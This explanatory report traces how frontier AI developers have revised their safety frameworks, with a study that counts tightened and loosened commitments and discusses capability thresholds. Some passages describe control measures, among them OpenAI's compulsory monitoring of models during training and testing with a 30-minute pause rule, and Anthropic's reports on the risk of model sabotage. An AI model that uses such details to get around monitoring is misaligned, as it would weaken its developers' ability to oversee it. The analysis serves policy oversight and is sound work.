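# How frontier AI developers have tightened their safety commitments

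## What frontier safety frameworks are and how they change

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will find out whether its most capable models could cause severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on a country's infrastructure, and what it will do if they could. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. Developers write these documents themselves, publish them on their own websites and revise them. Anthropic revised its policy five times between February and July 2026. Many revisions loosen an earlier promise, while some tighten one by adding a safeguard, raising a security requirement, or extending a rule to models that only the developer's own staff use.

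### The parts of a framework

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and listed nine recurring elements. Most of them concern thresholds, evaluations, safeguards or governance.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger protection. Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. In version 2.2 of its policy, for example, Anthropic set one at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company takes no measures against it. The dangers that frameworks cover most often are help with biological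 weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

Evaluations test how close a model has come to a threshold. For biological weapons, a developer may run trials that compare how far novices get with and without the model. A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, and METR found that in seven of the twelve frameworks the developer states an intention to draw out the model's full abilities during testing. Frameworks also specify when testing happens, typically during training, before release and again afterwards.

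Safeguards come in two main kinds. Some limit what users can get from a model, through filters, monitoring or restricted access. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief with the weights can run the model without any filters. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It maintains ASL-3 to guard against its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons. This level combines classifiers that block dangerous exchanges with access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the filters, and security controls. For weight security alone, developers often refer to the RAND Security Levels, a scale from SL1 to SL5 named after the research organisation RAND. Higher levels protect against more capable attackers.

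Governance covers who weighs the evidence and who decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to harm and from which the company derives its thresholds.

METR found that all twelve frameworks included safeguards on deployment and a procedure for updating the framework, but only eight included conditions under which the developer would stop developing a model.

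### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment links a threshold to safeguards. If a model reaches a certain ability, the developer will take certain measures. This lets a company keep building while a danger is still hypothetical, and decide before the pressure of a launch what it will do if the danger becomes real.

One example is the cybersecurity rule in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI has had to apply. The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets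 given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Earlier models had reached only High. The company tightened security around Astra, paused internal work that did not meet the new controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. By 1 September it had run more evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

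OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards while it was still unsure whether the threshold had been met. This was the cautious reading of the framework, and the choice was OpenAI's. People inside the company also judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as the framework requires. A revision can change the threshold, the timing of tests, the safeguards required, or who makes the decision.

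Anthropic has come to doubt that one company can keep the strictest commitments of this type alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, opens with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risk acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, divided those measures into two columns of a table, one for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and one for industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, argues that if one developer pauses while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. It has kept some commitments that depend on competitors.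 For instance, if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model able to automate AI research, it will delay that model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

### Where frameworks came from

METR introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year. OpenAI published its framework, labelled Beta, on 18 December, and Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024. Later that month, sixteen companies agreed at an international AI summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks, and four more have since joined them.

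Twelve developers have published frontier safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Seven of them published their first framework within about two weeks in February 2025, according to the dates in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version to trace what changed between them, and found that three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Five developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) had not issued a second version by September 2026, when his corpus ends.

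The table lists the framework versions from the six developers whose revisions matter most for judging whether commitments have tightened, and how each developer reported its changes. A redline is a copy of the text with every edit marked.

| Developer and document | Versions | Developer's account of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 Sept 2023), 2.0 (15 Oct 2024), 2.1 (31 Mar 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 Feb 2026), 3.1 (2 Apr 2026), 3.2 (29 Apr 2026), 3.3 (26 May 2026), 3.4 (8 July 2026) | Lists of changes for 2.0 and 2.1; a blog post for 3.0; redlines for the others |
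| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 Dec 2023), 2 (15 Apr 2025) | List of twelve changes |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 Feb 2025), 3.0 (22 Sept 2025), 3.1 (17 Apr 2026) | Blog posts for 2.0 and 3.0; a list for 3.1 |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, later Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1 (3 Feb 2025), 2 (7 Apr 2026) | List of changes |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | 1 (8 Feb 2025), second version (Feb 2026) | List of changes |
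| xAI, Risk Management Framework, later Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | Drafts (10 and 20 Feb 2025), then 20 Aug 2025, 30 Dec 2025 and 30 June 2026 | None |

Anthropic's policy has not moved since the summer: on 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed 3.4 as the current version.

It is less clear whether OpenAI has changed its framework. On 18 August 2026, the company wrote that it "will evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover the safeguards it was adding to training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported this the same day as a rewrite already under way. (Hugging Face hosts AI models.) On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new Preparedness Framework among its posts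 from 7 October to 9 November. The April 2025 version, under which OpenAI rated Astra, therefore appears to be still in force.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document called the Frontier Governance Framework, the same name Microsoft uses for its framework. It explains how OpenAI's practices fit new legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) presented it as an application of the Preparedness Framework, which "remains the foundation". Anthropic has a similar companion document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. These documents make it harder to compare versions of a framework, because a commitment removed from the framework may appear in its companion, often in different words.

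### Who may change the text

Developers may revise their own safety frameworks. OpenAI (2023) introduced its framework as a "living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase for its own. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Laws in California and the European Union now put conditions on how developers publish revisions, but developers still set their own thresholds and safeguards.

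Developers also decide how often to review their frameworks. Microsoft first promised to discuss possible improvements every six months, then changed this to at least every twelve months in its 2026 version.

Developers sometimes change a framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same label, mostly to correct spelling, links or formatting. But Meta changed its framework's scope when it replaced version 1.1 in March 2025 and kept the number, so copies of version 1.1 downloaded a few weeks apart can differ in scope. Meta deleted the words "match or" from the sentence that sets the scope, so the framework still covered models that exceed the abilities of existing frontier models but no longer covered those that only equal them.

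### Text, practice and announcements

A claim that a developer has "tightened its commitments" can refer to the text of its framework, to what the company does, or to what it announces in a blog post or at a product launch. Any one of these can change without the others changing.

A developer can fall short of its own framework and then change the framework to fit what its teams can manage. When Anthropic replaced version 1.0 of its policy in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several lapses. It had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and the tests in one domain had not established the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. In the new version, it extended the interval between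 evaluations to six months because, it said, short deadlines led to rushed tests.

Developers can also adopt measures that their written frameworks don't require, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system and a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. For models at or above the level of its Sol model, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory in all reinforcement learning and in all evaluations where the model can use tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the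 monitored models. The company said these measures go beyond its current Preparedness Framework, which means it could relax the 30-minute rule without amending the framework.

A public pledge can become part of a developer's written policy, as one of Anthropic's did within a few months. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic pledged to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. The policy then in force required a case of this kind only once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, and Anthropic concluded that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not. It published the report anyway, on 10 February 2026, because ruling out the threshold had come to depend on more subjective judgements than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy broadened the pledge into a requirement for regular Risk Reports on Anthropic's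 models. The same revision moved the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the industry.

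## What counts as a tightening, and how common tightenings are

One revision can tighten some commitments and loosen others, as version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy did, so judging which way a framework has moved requires comparing the old and new texts commitment by commitment. Zhu did this for twelve revisions by seven developers and found that three quarters of the changes were loosenings and one quarter were tightenings. He also found 173 new commitments, and how common tightenings look depends a great deal on how many of these one counts as tightenings.

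### How to tell whether a commitment has tightened

A tightening is a change that makes a commitment broader or firmer, makes it apply earlier, makes it easier for outsiders to check, or gives it heavier consequences. A loosening does the opposite, and dropping a commitment altogether counts as one. Zhu wrote a codebook, a set of rules for sorting passages of text, to apply this distinction consistently. He counts as a commitment any sentence in which the developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly. He does not count sentences that describe risks, define terms or report past tests.

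Zhu calls a change material if it alters at least one of six features of a commitment. New wording with the same force and new section numbers do not count.

| Feature | What it covers | Hypothetical tightening |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, risks or activities the commitment covers | A rule for released models now also covers models that only staff use |
| Threshold or trigger | When the commitment applies | Safeguards become compulsory at a lower level of ability |
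| Actor | Who does or checks the work | An outside laboratory repeats the developer's tests |
| Obligation strength | How firmly the developer commits | "We aim to" becomes "we will" |
| Disclosure scope | What the developer shares, and with whom | A government body receives full test results instead of a summary |
| Consequence | What the developer must do after a given result | A failed test stops a release instead of prompting a review |

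Obligation strength has four levels. The strongest level covers "must", "will" and "commit to", along with plain statements of practice in the present tense, which Zhu reads as standing promises. The second covers "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", the third "may", "could" and "consider", and the weakest "recommend" and "encourage". Google DeepMind weakened one commitment by two levels in September 2025. In version 2.0 of its framework, the company said it would update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is acceptably safe, through adversarial testing and new threat models. In version 3.0, it said it "may" update them if it thinks this necessary.

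Zhu considered tracking only these verbs, which would be simpler, but decided against it. Most of the material changes he found concerned scope, actor or consequence, which can change while the verb stays the same.

Zhu treats deletions from a list differently depending on how the list was introduced. If a developer promises to test for dangers "including" cyberattacks and later deletes cyberattacks, Zhu counts the deletion as a loosening, because the list set the scope of the promise. If the original wording was "for example", the deletion is not material, because the promise was never limited to the items listed.

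To compare two versions, Zhu matches each commitment in the earlier text with the passage on the same subject in the later one. He then records one of six outcomes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. A strengthened commitment is a tightening. Zhu groups weakened, removed and relocated commitments as loosenings.

A relocated commitment is one that now appears only in a companion document or a list of recommendations. For instance, Anthropic dropped its plans for independent audits of its security programme from its policy in version 3.0, but its Frontier Compliance Framework has a more general statement that the company regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. One could argue that a relocation isn't a loosening if the companion document binds the developer just as firmly. Zhu found only eight relocations, so how they are classified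 hardly affects the totals.

### Changes that move both ways

Meta's treatment of high-risk models is harder to score. Under version 1.1 of its framework, a model reached the High threshold if it gave significant help towards a catastrophic outcome, and Meta said it would not release such a model externally. Under version 2, from April 2026, Meta can deploy one if it has validated that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower and has strong evidence that they withstand attempts to defeat them. In its list of changes, Meta describes this as a move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

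A High result no longer means that Meta will refuse to release the model, so the new rule looks looser. But under the old text, Meta was also supposed to reduce the risk of such a model to moderate levels, so it could arguably have done that and then released the model under the rules for moderate risk. If so, the practical difference is smaller than the two labels suggest, and the demand for evidence of robustness is a real addition. Zhu scored the change as weakened and flagged it as mixed.

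Zhu counts every change that moves in both directions as a loosening. The rule has a good rationale, since a developer could otherwise make up for a lost limit by adding detail elsewhere in the same commitment, but it also raises the share of loosenings. When Zhu left out the 54 mixed changes, that share fell from 75% to 70%. Loosenings would still be a majority, at about 58%, even if every mixed change counted as a tightening.

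### Commitments with no predecessor

How additions are counted affects the result more. A new commitment has no earlier text to compare it with, so Zhu records it separately and leaves it out when comparing tightenings with loosenings. If all 173 additions counted as tightenings, tightenings would make up about 52% of all material changes.

That figure is too high for several reasons. One is that some apparent additions reflect gaps in the record. The 2024 framework from Naver, a South Korean internet company, is public only as an English summary, and Zhu warns that his comparison overstates how much was new in the version that replaced it.

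New text can also give a developer more freedom. A clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 lets the company consider how much risk its model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Both clauses were new, but Zhu scored them as weakenings because they change what happens after a worrying result.

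Whether a commitment is new can be a matter of judgement. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment once a model was notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort), or once six months of further improvements had accumulated. Version 3.0 has no such rule but requires Risk Reports every three to six months. In the first round of coding, the old rule was recorded as removed, which would make the reporting schedule look like a new commitment. Zhu later decided that the schedule had replaced the rule, and scored the rule as weakened.

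An addition tightens a framework if it requires something of the developer that the old text did not, and if it does not replace a stronger commitment removed in the same revision. Zhu did not sort the additions by this test, so the true share of tightenings is probably between a quarter and a half, and closer to a quarter if many of the additions replace stronger commitments or require little of the developer.

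### What the twelve revisions contain

Zhu's data cover 710 commitments. One of Anthropic's Claude language models first coded them using the codebook. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the results individually and accepted the other 466 after spot-checking 45 and finding one error. He also had the model repeat the coding three times. These runs agreed closely with his final decisions on the outcome for each commitment, scoring 0.91 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

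Zhu names the lack of a second human coder as the study's main limitation. The agreement shows that language models apply his rules consistently, but not that another researcher would read the texts the same way. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments and classed 77% and 78% of changes as loosenings, compared with Zhu's 85%. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is also one of the companies studied, but there is little sign of leniency, since its two revisions have some of the highest shares of loosening.

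The table gives the result for each revision. The second column counts existing commitments that changed materially, and the last counts additions.

| Revision | Commitments changed | Loosened | Share tightened | New commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 57 | 47 | 18% | 22 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 60 | 56 | 7% | 26 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 32 | 30 | 6% | 10 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 23 | 17 | 26% | 8 |
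| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 16 | 6 | 63% | 11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 24 | 11 | 54% | 57 |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 13 | 9 | 31% | 8 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 15 | 11 | 27% | 9 |
| xAI 10 Feb to 20 Feb 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| xAI Feb to Aug 2025 | 27 | 17 | 37% | 7 |
| xAI Aug to Dec 2025 | 4 | 1 | 75% | 5 |
| xAI Dec 2025 to June 2026 | 34 | 24 | 29% | 10 |
| **All** | **306** | **230** | **about 25%** | **173** |

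(Zhu's tables differ by one on the number of tightenings in Google DeepMind's version 3.0, so the overall share is approximate.)

These figures leave out the commitments that stayed the same. When those are included, about one in seven existing commitments tightened at the next revision, three in seven loosened and three in seven stayed the same.

Three revisions tightened more than they loosened. Google DeepMind's version 3.1, from April 2026, strengthened ten commitments and loosened six. Meta's version 2, also from April 2026, strengthened thirteen and loosened eleven. Its 57 additions are a third of all additions in the study. xAI's December 2025 revision made only four changes to existing text, too few to draw much of a conclusion from.

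All three appeared in or after December 2025. Across all twelve revisions, the share of loosenings was 78% before 1 January 2026, when California's law on frontier AI frameworks took effect, and 72% after. With so few revisions in each period, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic's two revisions account for 103 of the 230 loosenings. Without Anthropic, the share of loosenings falls to 67%, which is still a majority.

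A bigger problem with judging safety from these numbers is that every change counts equally. The end of Anthropic's unilateral commitment to pause counts as one change, as does Microsoft's switch to less frequent reviews of its framework. Meta's version 2 counts as a net tightening even though it replaced "Do not release". A majority of tightenings in a revision is a reason to check which commitments changed, but it cannot show whether the framework as a whole became stricter.

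The counts also leave out seven revisions: Anthropic's move from 2.0 to 2.1, Google DeepMind's from 1.0 to 2.0, and the five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline. Zhu excluded those five because he was mainly interested in changes that developers do not disclose. He traced one of them separately, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found four weakened commitments, one new commitment and no tightenings.

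### What developers' own accounts leave out

A list of tightenings drawn only from developers' blog posts and changelogs would be misleading, though it would be the easiest to compile. Zhu tested whether someone who read only the developer's account of a revision would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction. By this strict measure, developers failed to identify 52% of tightenings (28 of 54) and 70% of loosenings (130 of 187). These figures exclude xAI, which published no accounts.

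A list drawn from the announcements would thus undercount tightenings but overstate their share of all changes. It would contain 57 loosenings and 26 tightenings, half of the tightenings in the texts. Tightenings would make up 31% of the list, compared with 22% of the changes in the texts.

The distortion is greatest for Google DeepMind's version 3.1. The company's list of changes identifies eight of the ten tightenings but none of the six loosenings. It mentions the topics of at least three of the loosenings, but doesn't indicate whether those commitments became tighter or looser.

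Vagueness of this kind explains most of the gap. If mentioning the right topic counts as reporting a change, developers failed to report 30% of tightenings and 33% of loosenings, which is no real difference. Microsoft, for example, listed "adjusting the update cadence" in its changelog without saying that reviews would become less frequent, and Google DeepMind wrote that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions in the revision that removed a "2x" figure from one of them.

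Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The staff who write a changelog may simply care most about the measures they have just introduced. Even so, on the strict measure, developers failed to clearly identify 62% of new commitments. Not every developer reported its tightenings more fully than its loosenings. Anthropic's account of its first revision missed six of the ten tightenings but fewer than half of the loosenings.

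The codes for what developers announced are less reliable than the codes for direction. When the two other Claude models judged whether an account had announced a change, mentioned only its topic or left it out, their agreement with Zhu was about 0.6, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. The contrast between 52% and 70% is therefore less certain than the finding that most changes loosen. However, the contrast remained after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and made corrections. The figures before that were 50% and 75%.

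A redline shows what changed, but readers still have to work out for themselves whether a marked passage has become stricter. The redline for Anthropic's version 3.1 marks all five material changes, among edits to dates and single words. For two of the five, Anthropic published nothing that says whether the text became stricter or looser.

### Scoring frameworks against a fixed list

Another way to detect changes in a framework is to grade each version against the same list of good practices. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework receives one of seven scores between 0 and 100% on each criterion, and its total is a weighted average across risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

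This method handles additions more simply than Zhu's because nobody has to decide whether a new commitment had a predecessor. The commitment raises the score if it satisfies a criterion and otherwise has no effect. But the score doesn't reflect changes on subjects outside the 65 criteria, which is partly why Zhu rejected this approach for his own study. A modest tightening may also be too small to lift a framework from, say, 25% to 50%.

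xAI revised its framework in August 2025 and Google DeepMind revised its own in September, while Stelling and colleagues were working on their study. The researchers list the changes that lowered each company's scores but give only the new scores, so the size of each drop is unknown.

| Developer | Change | Criteria on which the score fell, with the later score |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Dropped its commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards | Outside verification of deployment safeguards (0%), outside repetition of safeguard tests (0%), external auditors (10%) |
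| xAI | Replaced firm wording with "may", including on telling law enforcement about threats | Escalation after incidents (50%), sharing information with outside bodies (25%) |
| Google DeepMind | Replaced a list of what it would monitor after release with a general phrase, and made updates to safety cases optional | Monitoring whether safeguards work (50%) |
| Google DeepMind | Defined its capability thresholds less precisely | Definition of thresholds (25%), definition of acceptable risk (10%) |
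| Google DeepMind | Allowed comparison with competitors' risks in deployment decisions | Definition of acceptable risk (10%) |
| Google DeepMind | Replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function" | Committee that advises management on risk (10%) |

Overall, Google DeepMind scored 20% and xAI 16%. The median for all twelve companies was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest, at about 35%.

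Zhu classed the same passages as loosenings, but this is only partial confirmation, because he used several of them to calibrate his codebook. He also found that ten of the 27 commitments xAI changed in August 2025 became stronger. Stelling and colleagues list only changes that lowered scores, so a reader who saw only their list would think the revision simply weakened xAI's commitments.

The scoring study by Stelling and colleagues covers revisions that Zhu did not trace. According to the study, Google DeepMind dropped its fixed evaluation schedule and its target date for implementing the framework when it moved from version 1.0 to 2.0. The company also made its safeguards depend on whether the industry as a whole adopted similar ones.

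Scores also show how strict a framework is, which a count of changes does not. A company that goes from 10% to 25% on a criterion has tightened its commitment but still scores poorly. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best commitment came from outside the five developers that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Developers further from the frontier may promise more because they are less likely to have to act on their promises. The researchers scored only the frameworks, so a company with good internal practice but few written commitments would score poorly.

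Longer frameworks are not necessarily stricter either. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which draws on a panel of experts, the same five developers had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. But the institute judged that these frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or clear authority over decisions. Each of Meta's 57 new commitments needs the same scrutiny before it counts as a tightening.

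## Capability thresholds: added, defined or given numbers

A developer that says it has "clarified" or "sharpened" its capability thresholds may have added a threshold, defined an existing one more precisely, or given one a number. Adding a threshold tightens a framework if no existing threshold covers the same danger. Defining a threshold more precisely or giving it a number can make it easier or harder to cross.

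Suppose a framework requires safeguards once a model "substantially" speeds up AI research. A cautious company might apply them at a 50% speed-up, while a less cautious one might wait until research goes three times as fast. If the company replaces "substantially" with "by a factor of two", outsiders can check more easily whether it has kept its promise. The company can no longer wait for a tripling, but it can now ignore a 50% speed-up. Whether the change tightens the commitment therefore depends on how the company would have read the old wording.

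A capability threshold can affect what a developer does even if it has no number. OpenAI describes its Critical threshold for cybersecurity only in words, and that threshold led the company to tighten security around Astra.

### Thresholds that developers added, split or dropped

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in version 2.0 of its policy. A model would cross it if it could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, or if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. In the same revision, Anthropic demoted an older threshold, for models able to replicate and adapt on their own, to a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint leads to more testing and faster preparation, but no longer automatically requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it no longer thought these abilities, at the level it had first considered,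 called for ASL-3 safeguards.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, from March 2025, added a threshold for weapons. Until then, the policy had covered only help for people with basic technical training. The new threshold covers models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic defined this as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to come close to a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. It said the addition was meant to clarify which abilities would need more than ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards at the new threshold, but had not yet specified them. The addition does not make safeguards start any earlier, because a model this capable would almost certainly have crossed the lower threshold already.

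Anthropic also split its AI research threshold in two, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating AI development. Either ability was enough to cross the old threshold, so the split changed which safeguards each ability requires but not how easily a model triggers the first set of safeguards.

In version 2.1, Anthropic loosened its policy by dropping its commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. It said that thresholds do not naturally come in groups, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. A review may produce a new threshold, but it does not guarantee, as the old commitment did, that the next tests will exist in advance.

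The clearest addition is the threshold for harmful manipulation that Google DeepMind introduced in September 2025, in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the threshold puts into practice the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people. The previous version had no such threshold. Under version 3.0, a highly manipulative model can trigger safeguards and a safety case before external release.

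It is hard to say when a model would cross this threshold, though, because the framework does not list the high-stakes contexts or specify how large a change in beliefs would count. Google DeepMind labels the threshold "exploratory". Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the same wording and label.

Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it would instead handle the risk through its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These rules apply however persuasive a model is, but no level of persuasive ability now triggers stronger safeguards under the framework. In this respect, the change loosened OpenAI's commitments. Anthropic had never included persuasion. In a footnote to version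 2.0, it recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models but said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it.

In the same revision, OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium risk levels and kept High and Critical. It presented this as a clarification, saying the two remaining thresholds "map to specific operational commitments". A model now counts as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and as Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones.

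Dropping the two lower levels probably did not make the remaining thresholds harder to cross. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk, so the limit for release was already between medium and high. The bigger change is that OpenAI will now consider releasing a High model with appropriate safeguards. The public also no longer sees when a model moves from low to medium, which had shown that it was getting closer to a dangerous level.

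### What counts as doubling AI progress

Anthropic has rewritten its definition of dramatic acceleration in AI research three times since version 2.1. Under that version, a model would cross the threshold if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew, or looked set to grow, about 1,000-fold in one year. This was roughly the growth of two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated average growth at about 35-fold a year by multiplying 4.2 for growth in computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms, and an informal estimate of 3 for improvements made after the main training run. Two years at that rate gives 35 × 35, or roughly 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

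In version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic kept the comparison but left out the number. A model would cross the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The revision also dropped the separate threshold for automating an entry-level researcher and referred instead to the work of "large, top-tier teams".

Readers found the wording unclear. Anthropic acknowledged in April that it could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic said it meant the overall rate of progress.

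The two readings differ greatly. Under the first, doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Fitting two such years into one would make it grow 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Doubling researchers' productivity achieves less, because it speeds up improvements to algorithms but does not by itself give a company more chips. If computing power still triples and algorithms improve twice as fast, becoming nine times as efficient instead of three, effective compute grows 27-fold, which is a year and a half of normal progress. The table repeats the calculation with the estimates from version 2.1, treating improvements after training as research that also goes twice as fast.

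| Baseline | Normal year | Researchers twice as productive | Overall progress twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example in version 3.1 | 9-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold |
| Estimate for 2018–2024 | 35-fold | About 300-fold | About 1,200-fold |

The figures in the third column are generous because, as Anthropic points out, doubling research effort does not necessarily double the results. If doubling productivity made algorithms improve only 1.5 times as fast, growth in the first example would be about 16-fold. To reach 81-fold growth while computing power still triples, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' progress in one year, so researchers would need to be at least three times as productive.

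In version 3.1, Anthropic therefore chose the reading that is harder to meet, which measures overall progress. A model that only doubled researchers' output would fall well short of the threshold on this reading, though it would have crossed it on the other. Anthropic said the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy, and version 2.1 supports this because it also measured overall progress.

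Other edits in version 3.1 did alter the test. A model now also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. That makes the threshold somewhat easier to trigger. But acceleration now counts only if much of it could plausibly come from automation and not from extra staff or chips. Anthropic also replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate of progress it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to AI research. Nobody can observe that rate once AI is contributing, so Anthropic has to estimate it.

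In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic said that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if it was much faster than it would be without AI. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the expected rate without AI and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three generations of models.

For example, suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year but would now grow only threefold without AI's help. If AI keeps growth at ninefold, one year brings as much progress as two years would without AI (3 × 3 = 9). This could have met the numerical test in version 3.1. Under version 3.4, growth would have to reach 81-fold a year (9 × 9).

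Anthropic also changed a second condition, which previously required only that the trend "could lead to" still greater acceleration and now requires that this seem likely. Both changes make the threshold harder to cross, so this revision loosens the commitment. Anthropic says the threshold should capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, and that AI which only offsets a slowdown may not lead there. That is a reasonable account of the threshold's purpose, but in the example AI is responsible for half of all progress, and a company that depends on its models that much already has to trust their work.

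### Help with chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has also changed both of its weapons thresholds since version 2.1. Version 3.0 covers only chemical and biological weapons, while earlier versions also covered radiological and nuclear ones. A new condition, that the weapons have "serious potential for catastrophic damages", further narrows the lower threshold, which covers help to people with basic technical training.

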